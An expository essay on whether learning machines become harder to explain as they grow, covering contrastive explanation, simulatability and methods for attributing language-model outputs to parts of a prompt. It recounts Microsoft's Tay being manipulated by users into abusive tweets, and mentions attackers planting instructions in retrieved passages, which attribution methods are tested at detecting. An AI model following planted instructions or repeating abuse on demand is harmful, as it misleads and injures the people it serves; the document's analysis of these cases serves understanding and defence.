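# Why the responses of learning machines become harder to explain as their data and algorithms grow

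## The claim that growing machines are harder to explain

A learning machine is a computer system that computes its responses with numbers it acquired from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems, image classifiers and most chatbots are learning machines. Their makers can report how accurate they are, but often cannot tell a particular loan applicant why the system turned her down. Engineers call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but learn little from the computation in between.

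Marc Lanovaz, a behaviour analyst at the University of Montreal, argued in *Some Characteristics and Arguments in Favor of a Science of Machine Behavior* (2022) that machines' responses become harder to explain as the machines take in more data and run more complex algorithms over time. He gave this as one reason to study machine behaviour, by which he means any observable change that a machine produces in its surroundings, such as a tweet, a movement or a recommended video. He wants to extend behaviour analysis to machines. This field, which goes back to B. F. Skinner's work in the 1930s, explains what an organism does by what happens around it, and leaves the brain to physiologists.

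### How a learned model produces a response

Take a very small learning machine that decides on loans. Its input, meaning what it receives when it has to respond, is a form with two entries, the applicant's income and debt in thousands. It computes a score,

score = a × income − b × debt,

and approves the loan if the score is at least 15. An engineer chose the shape of this formula and the threshold. The numbers *a* and *b* are the parameters, and the engineer did not choose those. They came from training. A training program starts with arbitrary values for *a* and *b*, runs the formula on the records of past borrowers, compares its responses with what those borrowers actually did, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the errors. It repeats this many times. The past records are the training data, and the formula together with its final parameters is the model.

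Suppose training ends with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 20, and the machine approves her. Anyone can work out why. With the same income, she would have been refused if her debt were above 12.5. This machine is easy to explain, even though it learned its parameters from data, as the largest systems do.

A neural network chains many sums of this kind. The results of one layer pass through a simple non-linear operation (replacing every negative number with zero, for example) and become the inputs to the next layer. Large networks have billions of parameters, but their engineers still write only the layout of the layers and the training procedure.

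Language models, the networks behind current chatbots, work on text that a program has cut into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The text that the model receives is the prompt, and for each token in its vocabulary the model computes a score for how well that token would continue the prompt. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

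*p*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*),

where *T*, the temperature, is a setting that the operator chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text until the response is complete. Engineers call the random draw sampling. At a temperature close to zero the top-scoring token wins practically every time, and higher temperatures give the others more of a chance.

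Sampling complicates explanations of a model's answers. Suppose that a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08. The program will draw "Sydney" about eight times in a hundred. Asking why the machine answered "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" then raises two questions. The first is why the model gave "Sydney" a probability as high as 0.08, which depends on its parameters and training data. The second is why the program drew "Sydney" this time, and the only answer is the random number it used.

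In most such systems, training stops before release, and the parameters stay fixed until the maker trains the model again. Some machines keep learning while in use, so their responses depend on the current input and on every earlier input that changed their parameters. The same text can therefore serve first as an input and then as training data.

### The argument in steps

Lanovaz does not number his steps, but the argument runs as follows.

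1. Machines take in more and more data.
2. The algorithms they run grow more complex.
3. It therefore becomes harder to explain why a machine gives one response rather than another.
4. Engineers cannot always predict how a machine will respond to a given input.
5. Scientists should therefore study machine behaviour from outside, by changing what a machine encounters and recording what it does.

Lanovaz supports some of these steps better than others. To show that machines are growing, he first cites estimates that there were about two connected devices per person in 2015 and would be nine by 2030. He concedes that a larger number of machines would not by itself justify a science of their behaviour. He then writes that machines are also getting "smarter", citing a chapter on trends in deep learning, an article on artificial intelligence in healthcare, and one on computing power in wireless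 devices. He restates "smarter" as more data and more algorithmic complexity, and adds that, as a result, it gets harder and harder to explain "why they exhibit one specific response over another". The whole argument depends on this last claim, but Lanovaz gives no reference or reason for it and seems to take it as obvious.

The claim may well be true, but whether it holds could depend on how one reads the two quantities he names, since both are ambiguous. "Data taken as input" might mean that each response draws on more information, as when a loan machine reads two hundred entries instead of two. It might also mean that the machine learned from more examples, and the two-parameter loan machine could learn from ten million borrowers and remain as easy to explain as before. "Algorithmic complexity" is also ambiguous, because the program that trains a network can be short while the trained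 network, which produces the responses, is enormous.

The claim about prediction has its own references, including two 2021 articles with "black box problem" in their titles. Lanovaz attributes the failure to predict responses directly to the complexity of the machines. He does not argue that engineers fail to predict responses because they fail to explain them, although a reader could easily get that impression.

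He is also a determinist, like other behaviour analysts, and writes that with enough experiments and full access to a machine's initial conditions, scientists should be able to predict what it does. He compares the problem to predicting the weather, since in practice nobody can take all the starting conditions into account or follow all their effects. He doubts that even the source code of the proprietary systems behind services such as Facebook and Netflix would allow anyone to predict specific responses without an experiment.

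### Tay

Lanovaz repeatedly uses the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft's engineers wanted Tay to talk like a teenage girl. Writing rules for this is nearly impossible because, as New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes, real conversation is too unruly and depends too much on context. So the engineers used machine learning. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), they trained Tay on anonymised public data and material written by professional comedians, then let it learn more patterns from the people who wrote to it.

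A few hours after the launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Tay began to tweet similar language. Within 16 hours of the launch it had tweeted more than 95,000 times, and Microsoft suspended the account. Two days after the launch, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

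Lanovaz cites Tay as evidence that engineers who knew the algorithms and the code still could not predict the machine's behaviour "in the wild". Many of the offensive tweets are easy to explain, however, because users dictated them through a function that made Tay repeat whatever it was told to repeat. IEEE Spectrum describes the function as built in, while other accounts leave open whether Microsoft's engineers wrote it or Tay acquired it. Other tweets were learned responses. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". Explaining why Tay gave that answer rather than a plain yes would require the messages it had learned from and a record of how they had changed it.

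The claim that the engineers *could not* predict Tay's behaviour, rather than merely did not, is also open to dispute. Presumably nobody could have foreseen the sentence about Gervais word for word, but several people thought it was easy to predict, more generally, that a bot learning from strangers on Twitter would pick up abuse. *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016), published in MIT Technology Review a day after the launch, called the outcome unsurprising and avoidable. The game developer Zoë Quinn argued that Microsoft should have planned for it, given how much abuse there is on Twitter. Caroline Sinders, whom New America quotes, considered it a design flaw if people can teach a bot to be racist.

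So Tay is decent evidence that engineers can fail to foresee what their machine will do, but poor evidence that growth was the cause. Tay went wrong because of the messages it received from users after its release, and a much smaller program that repeated users' messages on demand would have produced many of the same tweets. Showing a trend would also require comparing smaller machines with larger ones, or older with newer, and Lanovaz offers no such comparison.

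He suggests that studying Tay's behaviour under different inputs might have prevented the incident. He is surely right about the repeating function, which one hostile tester would have found in minutes. It is less clear that testing would have prevented the learned responses, because Tay kept changing after its release and an earlier test would have shown only how it behaved at the time.

### Obstacles that have nothing to do with size

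Three years before Lanovaz, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) called for such a field under nearly the same name in *Machine behaviour*, a *Nature* review by 23 researchers from computer science, biology, economics and other disciplines. They gave three reasons: algorithms are everywhere, their complexity makes some of their behaviour difficult or impossible to work out analytically, and these two facts together make it hard to foresee how algorithms will affect society.

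Their account of complexity overlaps with Lanovaz's and is more detailed. They observe that the code specifying a model's architecture and training can be simple while the result is very complex, often so complex that the scientists who made the model find it hard to interpret. They add that interpretability research is making some progress. They also name data as an obstacle, and unlike Lanovaz they distinguish its size (the number of examples) from its dimensionality (the number of entries in each example). They write that both add complexity to understanding machine behaviour, but they support this with only one sentence and one reference, and they explain the mechanism no better than Lanovaz does.

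Even where mathematics applies, it may not help. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a solution can be fully describable but too long for anyone to decipher. They cite the 1977 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on a computer to check many separate cases. Readers can inspect every step of that proof, but none can hold all of it in mind.

They add two obstacles that do not appear in Lanovaz's sentence about growth. The first is trade secrecy, though Lanovaz mentions proprietary code elsewhere in his article as a reason for testing commercial systems from outside. Companies keep the source code, structure and training data of the most widely used systems secret, and in many settings outsiders can observe only inputs and outputs. A bank could create the same obstacle for the loan machine with two parameters by refusing to publish them. Secrecy makes a response harder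 to explain for a journalist or a regulator than for the company's own engineers, who start with much more information.

The second obstacle is that a machine's environment changes, sometimes because of the machine itself. A trading program moves the prices it then responds to. Rahwan and colleagues note that machines can also produce new behaviour through contact with the world and with one another, in ways nobody can predict precisely. Even very simple programs can do this. In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, Iyad Rahwan contrasts a washing machine, whose functions and malfunctions engineers can describe almost completely, with a rule-based program that only repeats or retweets messages. He says the program is hardly intelligent, but once it interacts with people and other programs, its consequences are much harder to foresee from its design.

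If a program of a few lines can surprise its author, as in Rahwan's example, a program does not have to be complex to be unpredictable. Complexity might still make surprises more frequent or harder to explain afterwards, and that is the claim worth testing.

### Three questions in one claim

Lanovaz's argument treats three questions as one: whether anyone can explain a given response, whether anyone can predict it, and whether anyone can study it without examining the machine's internals. The answers can differ for the same machine. The following sections discuss each question in turn.

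Prediction does not require explanation. A typist who knows nothing about a keyboard's circuitry can still predict that pressing "k" will make "k" appear on the screen. Lanovaz uses this example to set aside behaviour so predictable that it is not worth a behavioural scientist's time. He treats a random number generator the same way, because scientists who already know the distribution of its outputs know what to expect over many trials, even though they cannot predict the next number. A language model with a known temperature is partly similar. One may be able to predict how often it will answer "Sydney" without being able to predict the answer it gives today.

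Being able to explain a response does not guarantee being able to predict it either. A tweet that a user dictated to Tay is fully explained once somebody finds the user's message, but Microsoft's engineers could not have listed in advance what thousands of strangers would dictate. What counts as an explanation also matters, because explaining why a machine gave one response *rather than another* is a narrower task than giving the whole history of that response.

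Studying a machine from outside can be worthwhile even if machines do not become harder to explain as they grow. Lanovaz and colleagues built a web application that judges whether a patient's graph shows a clear change after treatment begins. Lanovaz writes that it may decide better than people do, but that neither researchers nor practitioners know what kinds of errors it makes. Feeding it many graphs and recording its decisions would be a sensible way to find out, even if the model inside is simple.

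Even if growing machines are harder to explain, it does not follow that they should be studied by observing them from outside. Lanovaz himself points out that hardware and software are not inaccessible in the way many covert events in human behaviour are, and that engineers can change the machine directly. If nobody can explain a machine's responses, engineers could look for better ways to read its computation. They could also build simpler machines, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions in the title of a 2019 article. Lanovaz cites that article for the unpredictability of machines.

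## What it means to explain one response rather than another

Lanovaz's claim concerns why a machine gives one response *over another*. Philosophers call an answer to this kind of question a contrastive explanation. The "fact" is the response that occurred, and the "foil" is the response that did not occur but that the asker compares with the fact.

Many people leave out the foil when they ask why something happened. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey that brought this philosophical and psychological work to AI researchers, gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The asker may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open it for her. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning,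 since being hot is an equally good reason to do either.

### A lender with three responses

Suppose the loan machine from the previous section has two thresholds instead of one. The score is still the income minus twice the debt, in thousands. The machine approves applicants who score 20 or more, refers those who score from 10 to just under 20 to a loan officer, and refuses those below 10. An applicant with an income of 28 and a debt of 10 scores 8, so the machine refuses her.

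Suppose she asks why it refused her rather than referring her. Her debt was one unit too high, since with a debt of 9 she would have scored 10. If she asks why it refused her rather than approving her, the answer is that her debt was six units too high, since with her income she would have needed a debt of 4 to reach 20. Both answers describe the same form and the same computation, and they differ only because she chose a different foil.

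Naming the foil still leaves more than one correct answer. The applicant would also have got her referral with an income of 30, or with an income of 29 and a debt of 9.5. Somebody has to choose among these answers, and a person who can pay off a loan but cannot get a raise will want to hear about the debt. This fits the working definition in Miller's *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a chapter for general readers, under which people can explain a decision if they understand why the system made it and how they could change the inputs to get a different one.

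A program that ignores the foil can easily answer the wrong question. Counterfactual explanations, which are common in machine learning, give a small change to the input that would have led to a different response. For this applicant, the smallest such change in debt is one unit, which would get her a referral but is little help if she wanted an approval. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse counterfactual and contrastive explanations. The two are distinct when there are several possible responses, but the difference blurs when there are only two, because there is then only one other response the program could have given.

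Language models are at the other extreme, because every other token in the vocabulary is a possible foil. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) gives the example "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty". His thirst explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he drank water rather than tea. Someone who asks why a model wrote "water" has to decide which of these two questions they want answered.

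### The difference that explains

Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* asks what makes a cause explain a fact relative to one foil and not another. A drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why the famine happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought. The government's failure to store food might explain why it happened in India.

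Lipton's proposal, now known as the difference condition, is that one explains why P rather than Q by citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he contracted paresis (a paralysis caused by late syphilis) and Jones did not, if Jones never had syphilis. If Jones had it too, one has to find another difference between them.

The philosopher David Lewis had suggested a different condition, that one should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. For example, he explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. Lipton objected that the invitation would meet this condition even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, since an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. But the invitation would then not explain why Lewis chose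 Monash.

The difference condition is easy to apply if one compares the refused applicant with someone the machine referred who also had an income of 28 but had a debt of 9. It is harder if the other person had an income of 40 and a debt of 15. That person also scored 10, because the higher income made up for the higher debt. Lipton admits that real cases nearly always differ in several ways, some of which work against each other, and he leaves open what an explanation should then include. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates his condition into description logics, which are formal languages for stating facts and definitions that a program can reason with. It concludes that listing the differences may not be enough to explain why the fact occurred and the foil did not, and also proposes requirements on what the two cases have in common.

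Lipton writes that the ideal experiment would compare a case with itself, and that people use a second case only because they cannot observe what Smith's life would have been like without paresis. With a machine, an engineer can come close to this ideal by running the same model on the same form with one entry changed, as long as the parameters stay fixed and the program reuses any random numbers.

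A complete causal account of a response may not explain why the machine gave that response rather than another. Lipton imagines giving the owner of a car that is belching black smoke a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature and the state of the engine. It may not help him much, because many of the causes of the smoke also keep the car running, and he cannot tell which of them to change. A record of every multiplication inside a neural network is a derivation of this kind. It implies the response, but most of its entries would probably also matter to the foil, the response the machine did not give. Miller accordingly distinguishes extracting and displaying a causal chain from explaining something to a person.

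A contrastive explanation can leave out everything that the fact and the foil share. Miller uses an imaginary classifier of spiders, beetles, bees and flies to show how much shorter this can make an explanation. To explain why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider, one can say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its wings or eyes. The same answer fails if the foil is a fly, which also has six legs. The relevant difference is then that beetles have two eyes in his simplified scheme and flies have five.

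Not all explanations are contrastive, according to the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber. Miller reports that they consider some why-questions to be requests for the whole causal chain that led to an event, usually out of curiosity. The distinction matters for Lanovaz's claim because following the whole chain takes more work through a billion parameters than through two. But a single entry on a form might still explain why a machine gave one response rather than another, however large the machine is.

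### Four kinds of answer

Even with a fact and a foil, a question may be incomplete. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, divides a why-question into the fact, the set of alternatives, and the kind of reason the asker wants. If someone asks why blood circulates through the body, "because the heart pumps it" and "to bring oxygen to the tissues" are both correct, but they answer different requests.

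People can want at least four kinds of reason for a machine's response. Miller illustrates them with an imaginary conversation between a user and an image classifier. The program labelled an image a spider rather than a beetle because the animal had eight legs, which is a fact about the *input*. It arrived at eight by counting the legs it found in the image, which is part of its *mechanism*. It associates eight legs with spiders because almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data had that label, which is part of its *training history*. Octopus was not a possible label because the program's makers built it only to classify arthropods, which is its *purpose*.

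The refused applicant could also get four such answers. The first is that her debt was 10 rather than 9. The second is that the program subtracts twice the debt from the income and compares the result with 10. The third is that it doubles the debt because, among past borrowers, an extra thousand of debt was as bad a sign as two thousand less income. The fourth is perhaps that the bank set the lower threshold at 10 because its loan officers could not handle more referrals. All four can be true at once. The applicant can do something about her debt, while a regulator might care more about the past borrowers.

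Sometimes the contrast determines which kind of explanation is possible. Suppose a person submits the same form in March and in June, and the machine refers her the first time and refuses her the second. No entry on the form can explain the difference, because the entries were identical. Somebody must have retrained the model or changed a threshold in between.

Rahwan and colleagues adapt a similar classification from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, who distinguished four questions about any behaviour. Applied to machines, the questions are as follows.

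| Tinbergen's question | What it asks about a machine |
|---|---|
| Mechanism | What triggers the behaviour now, and what computation produces it? |
| Development | How did the machine acquire it, through engineering, training or its own experience? |
| Function | What consequences make the behaviour persist, for example because users or companies like it? |
| Evolution | What incentives, market forces and earlier designs led to it? |

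This division differs slightly from the one in Miller's conversation. Tinbergen's mechanism covers both the input that triggers a response and the computation that follows, and in a machine we can separate the two. An outsider who can submit altered forms may find out which entry made the difference without seeing the code. Function and evolution are both about purpose and selection. Rahwan and colleagues point out that a website that does not try to maximise engagement may go out of business, so engagement-maximising algorithms become common whether or not anyone wants their side effects. They also suggest that some algorithms use certain features and ignore others only because those features were important in early successful applications.

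Knowing the input is often not enough to judge a response. Miller describes a recruitment tool that Amazon trained on more than ten years of its own hiring decisions. The tool almost never shortlisted women, and the word "women" on a CV seemed to be enough for a rejection. An explanation based on the input would correctly identify that word, but explaining why it counted against the applicant requires the training history.

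### Explanation and prediction

Like the typist in Lanovaz's keyboard example, a bank clerk may be able to predict responses that he cannot explain. Suppose the bank keeps a complete table of past forms and the machine's responses to them. If nobody has changed the model, the clerk can predict the response to any form in the table by looking it up, but he does not learn the reason for it. Suppose also that all past applicants had a debt of 10, and that the machine refused those with an income of 28, referred those with 34 and approved those with 40. A machine that ignored debt and compared income with thresholds of 30 and 40 would have left the same records. The clerk's predictions would be right in either case, but he could not say whether debt affected the refusals.

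A table of all *possible* forms would be more useful. It would include a row for an income of 28 and a debt of 9, and the clerk could compare rows to work out what made the difference. So a large enough table of predictions makes one kind of explanation possible, although he would still have to find the relevant rows. He would learn nothing from it about the training data or the bank's motives.

A prediction can also run in the opposite direction from an explanation. In a story by van Fraassen, a guest asks his host why a tower casts such a long shadow over the terrace. The host answers that the shadow is long because of the tower's height, and says he built the tower to commemorate Marie Antoinette. A housemaid later tells the guest that the host chose the height so that the shadow would reach the terrace at sunset. Anybody who knows a little trigonometry can calculate either the tower's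 height or the shadow's length from the other, but which explains the other depends on which story is true and on what the guest wants to know. Similarly, someone who learns that the lender refused an applicant with an income of 28 can infer that her debt was above 9, but the refusal does not explain the debt.

Conversely, we can sometimes explain an event afterwards that we could not have predicted, as with the tweets that users dictated to Tay. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor who knew about Smith's infection would not have predicted that he would develop it. The infection still explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis.

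Van Fraassen argues that a good answer can make the fact less probable. He imagines a thousand possible outcomes, ten of which have a probability of 0.099 each. One of these ten occurs. We then learn something that lowers the probability of this outcome to 0.09 but lowers that of every rival to less than 0.001. This information helps to explain why this outcome occurred rather than the others. Van Fraassen has no exact formula for how strongly an answer favours the fact, and says that he is less sure of this part of his theory than of the rest. But his example still shows that a change in the fact's probability is a poor measure of how good a contrastive explanation is.

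### Simulatability

Researchers nevertheless tend to measure the quality of explanations by prediction, since it is much easier to score. Simulatability is how well someone can work out a model's response from what they have been told about the model. The lender's formula and thresholds are a global explanation, one that covers the responses to all inputs, and anyone who can do the arithmetic can use them to predict every decision.

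Counterfactual simulatability measures how well a local explanation, which covers only one response, lets someone predict the model's responses to altered inputs. A tester shows people the explanation, changes the input, asks them what the model will do, and counts how often they are right.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, consider an explanation useful if it helps an outside observer, human or program, predict how a language model will behave on related inputs. They give the example of a model that refuses a prompt if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a silly policy, but an accurate description of it would be a good explanation because it would let people predict when the model will refuse too much or too little.

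These tests are useful, but they have several limitations. One is that an explanation's score depends partly on which altered inputs the tester chooses. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that the machine would have referred her if her debt had been one unit lower. She can now predict the response to an income of 28 and a debt of 9, but not to an income of 30 and a debt of 10. A tester who chose many inputs like the second would give the explanation a low score, even though it is true and answers exactly what she asked.

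A wrong explanation can also score well. If every test prompt with the word "bomb" also asks for help with a weapon, people will make the same predictions whether they think the model reacts to the word or to the request. The tester would have to include a question about bath bombs to tell the two apart. Someone using the complete table of possible forms would predict the lender's responses perfectly. Neither test requires knowing a system's training history or purpose.

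Explanations that come from the model itself add a further complication. Pres and colleagues train language models so that the models' descriptions of their own behaviour match what they do. Training can achieve this by changing either the descriptions or the behaviour. If it changes the behaviour, a high score shows that the description is accurate now, but not that the model described itself correctly before training.

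### What "harder to explain" could mean

Lanovaz does not say in what sense machines become harder to explain as they grow. He could mean that the explanations become *longer*. One unit of debt is enough to explain the lender's refusal to refer the applicant, while explaining another machine's response might require listing thirty entries that together made the difference.

He could also mean that explanations take *more work to find*. Even a short explanation can take a lot of work if an engineer has to try thousands of changes before finding the one that matters. Computer scientists have studied this difficulty mathematically for both sufficient reasons (sets of input features that fix the response whatever the other features are) and contrastive reasons (sets of features that would change the response if they were changed).

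Or explanations might be *harder for a person to use*. Miller writes that people looking for the reason behind a decision cannot keep more than five to seven variables in mind. He also notes that neural networks form "hidden" variables, such as new combinations of several inputs, which have no label a person could interpret. Even an explanation that mentions only one of these would mean nothing to the applicant.

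Finally, the explanations people get might become *less accurate*. Miller also imagines an online shop that recommends a book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and explains that customers who bought a book you looked at also bought this one. This explanation is plausible and easy to understand, but the real reason could be that the shop has too many copies in stock.

These four meanings are not independent, because one can often improve an explanation in one respect by making it worse in another. A bank that must give its reasons in one sentence will still do so when its machine reads many more entries. If that sentence leaves out more of what mattered, the explanations will be just as short and easy to read, and a study that measured only their length would find no change.

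## What happens to explanation as the input grows

Suppose the lender replaces its form with a list of yes/no questions, such as whether the applicant owns a home or has ever missed a payment. One question has two possible answers, and each further question doubles the number of possible combinations of answers, so *n* questions allow 2ⁿ. Ten questions allow 1,024 combinations, which a clerk could print out and search, but thirty allow about 1.07 billion.

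The number of possible explanations grows in the same way. Someone who explains a refusal mentions some of the applicant's answers and leaves out the others, and *n* answers have 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. A form with thirty answers therefore has about 1.07 billion subsets that someone could cite as the reason. This is probably the simplest argument that machines become harder to explain as they take in more input, though Lanovaz does not make it.

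Prompts are usually much longer than forms. To find out which part of a prompt made a difference, one can delete a part, run the model again and see whether the response changes. If the prompt has 1,000 tokens, deleting each of them once takes 1,000 runs. Deleting each pair takes 499,500, and each triple about 166 million. At one run per second, the single tokens would take 17 minutes, the pairs nearly six days and the triples more than five years.

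All these figures count what one *could* check. How much of it anyone has to check depends on the model.

### Features that add up and features that interact

The simplest case is a lender that gives each answer a fixed number of points and adds them up. Its score is

score = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

where *x*ᵢ is 1 if the applicant answered yes to question *i* and 0 if she answered no. Such a model is additive, and *n* + 1 numbers describe it completely, even though there are 2ⁿ possible forms.

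Explanations are also easy to find. If a refused applicant asks for the fewest answers she would have to change to be approved, the bank can calculate the points each change would add, sort the changes from largest to smallest, and add them in that order until her score reaches the threshold. With 1,000 questions, this takes 1,000 small calculations and no search through subsets of answers. The explanation could still be long. If she is 30 points short and no single change adds more than one point, she will have to change at least 30 answers.

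Features interact when the effect of one depends on another. Suppose a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by ten points if she has no guarantor but doesn't change it if she has one. A fixed number of points for missed payments can't express this, so the model needs an extra number for the pair. A model with an interaction for every pair of features needs 1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers. If any set of features can have its own effect, it needs 2ⁿ, as many as it would take to list its response to every form.

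| Yes/no features | Additive | With all pairs | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 31 | 466 | about 1.07 billion |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 500,501 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Adding features makes a model's description longer, but allowing features to interact lengthens it far more. For example, an additive model with 1,000 features takes fewer numbers to describe than an unrestricted model with ten.

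Even the last column is a worst case, because some models with many interactions are simple. For example, a lender might approve an applicant if and only if she gives an even number of yes answers. Every answer interacts with every other, yet one sentence describes the whole model. How hard its individual responses are to explain depends on the kind of reason one wants. Changing any one answer would reverse the decision, so a contrastive reason needs only one entry, but a sufficient reason needs all *n* because a single unknown answer leaves the decision open.

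### Attributing a response to parts of a prompt

Researchers cannot derive the interactions of a large language model from a formula, so they estimate them by running the model on altered inputs. They call this attribution, and it usually produces a score for each part of the input.

The short passage that explains a response can be hard to find in a long prompt. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Google's AI Overviews, which answers search queries from retrieved web pages. It once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to someone whose cheese would not stick. One of the retrieved texts was a joke comment from Reddit, and that comment explains the answer almost by itself.

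Deleting one passage at a time would probably have exposed the joke, but the method fails when either of two passages is enough to produce the same response. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the prompt gives the date, and another, planted by an attacker, contains an instruction to output that same date. Deleting either passage barely changes the response, because the other is still there, so both get scores near zero.

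The alternative of testing each passage alone fails when an answer depends on several passages combined. If one passage states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone supports the answer that Alice is taller than Charlie.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are meant to handle both cases. Imagine adding the passages to an empty prompt in random order and noting how much each one raises the probability of the original response when it arrives. The Shapley value of a passage is its average contribution over all possible orders. In symbols, the value of passage *i* is

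φᵢ = Σ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! × [*v*(*R* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*R*)],

where the sum runs over every set *R* of passages that does not contain *i*, |*R*| is the number of passages in *R*, and *v*(*R*) is the probability of the original response when the prompt contains only those passages. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the passages in *R* come before *i*.

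In this example there are two passages, and for simplicity we assume that the probability of the response is always 0 or 1. The methods then give these scores.

| Method | Both passages needed | Either passage enough |
|---|---|---|
| Test each passage alone | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Delete each passage | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Interaction of the pair | +1 | −1 |

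The Shapley values here credit both passages, but they are the same in both columns. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a contrastive explanation, because changing the response would require removing one passage in the first case and both in the second. The last row distinguishes the two cases. It gives the effect of the two passages together minus the sum of their separate effects, which is positive when both are needed and negative when they are redundant.

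Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Calculating them exactly requires running the model on every subset of the passages, which is about a million runs for 20 passages and about 10⁶⁰ for 200. In practice, researchers sample some of the orders in which the passages can be added. A hundred random orders of 200 passages take about 20,000 runs. Wang and colleagues report that the results are poor with few orders, while using many requires a very large amount of computation.

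They also argue that averaging hides important passages. "Alice is taller than Bob" contributes a lot if the passage about Bob and Charlie is already in the prompt, but little otherwise, and the many orders in which it contributes little lower its average. Their method therefore averages only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. To reduce the number of runs, it scores groups of passages, discards the lower-scoring half of the groups, splits the rest and repeats. Finding five passages among 200 takes about six rounds with ten groups each. In a test on one question-answering dataset, the method found 89% of the malicious passages that an attack had planted.

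### Betting that little of the input matters

The methods that need less computation assume that most of a long input has no effect on a given response. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) attributes a model's statements to sentences in the text it was given. It repeatedly deletes a random half or so of the sentences, records the probability of the original statement each time, and fits an additive model to the results using LASSO, a procedure that tends to set most weights to exactly zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence once would take 98 runs.

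They tested the method on two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat the alternatives they tried, including deleting one sentence at a time. When they planted a malicious instruction in a text, the method ranked it as the most influential sentence more than 95% of the time. An additive approximation can work well for sentences, at least when a few of them have most of the influence on the response.

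Attribution can take even less compute with access to the model's internals. Current language models compute attention weights, numbers that control how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. Averaging these weights gives good attributions for some models and bad ones for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned how much to rely on each of the components that produce the weights. This took about 64,000 runs per model. Attributing a new response then took less than half the time of a single run in their test, and the results were about as good as those of deletion methods that need 32 runs or more per response. Compared with a method that needs 32 runs, this one uses less compute overall after about 2,000 responses, even counting the training.

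An additive approximation cannot represent interactions, however many model runs it is fitted to. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review with the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". An additive attribution gives "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although neither word is praise by itself. Masking "never" switches the classifier's output from positive to negative.

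Older methods for finding interactions check every combination up to a chosen size, and the benchmarks for them stop at about 20 features. Kang and colleagues reach about 1,000. They start from the fact that one can always write the output as

*f*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^|*S* ∩ *T*| *F*(*T*),

where *S* is the set of words left unmasked, the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of words *T*, and |*S* ∩ *T*| is the number of words the two sets share. The weight *F*(*T*) measures how much that combination matters. Rewriting the output like this saves nothing by itself, since there are still 2ⁿ weights. The saving comes if almost all of them are close to zero. The lender that counts yes answers is an extreme case. If *S* is the set of questions answered yes, and approval counts as 1 and refusal as −1, its formula has a single non-zero weight.

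Kang and colleagues choose which words to mask using error-correcting codes, which engineers developed to recover messages from noisy signals. They use the codes to identify the few combinations that matter. With their settings, the method needs about 3,840 × log₂ *n* runs, or roughly 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000, so ten times the input requires only about 50% more runs. The settings are the same at every length, so this works only if longer inputs do not have many more important combinations. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when the interactions are not sparse.

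The reconstruction's accuracy is the share of the variation in the model's output that it predicts over 10,000 random maskings. On long inputs, it was up to 20% more accurate than additive methods. For one question about a text of 128 sentences, the top-ranked combination of three sentences matched the three that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

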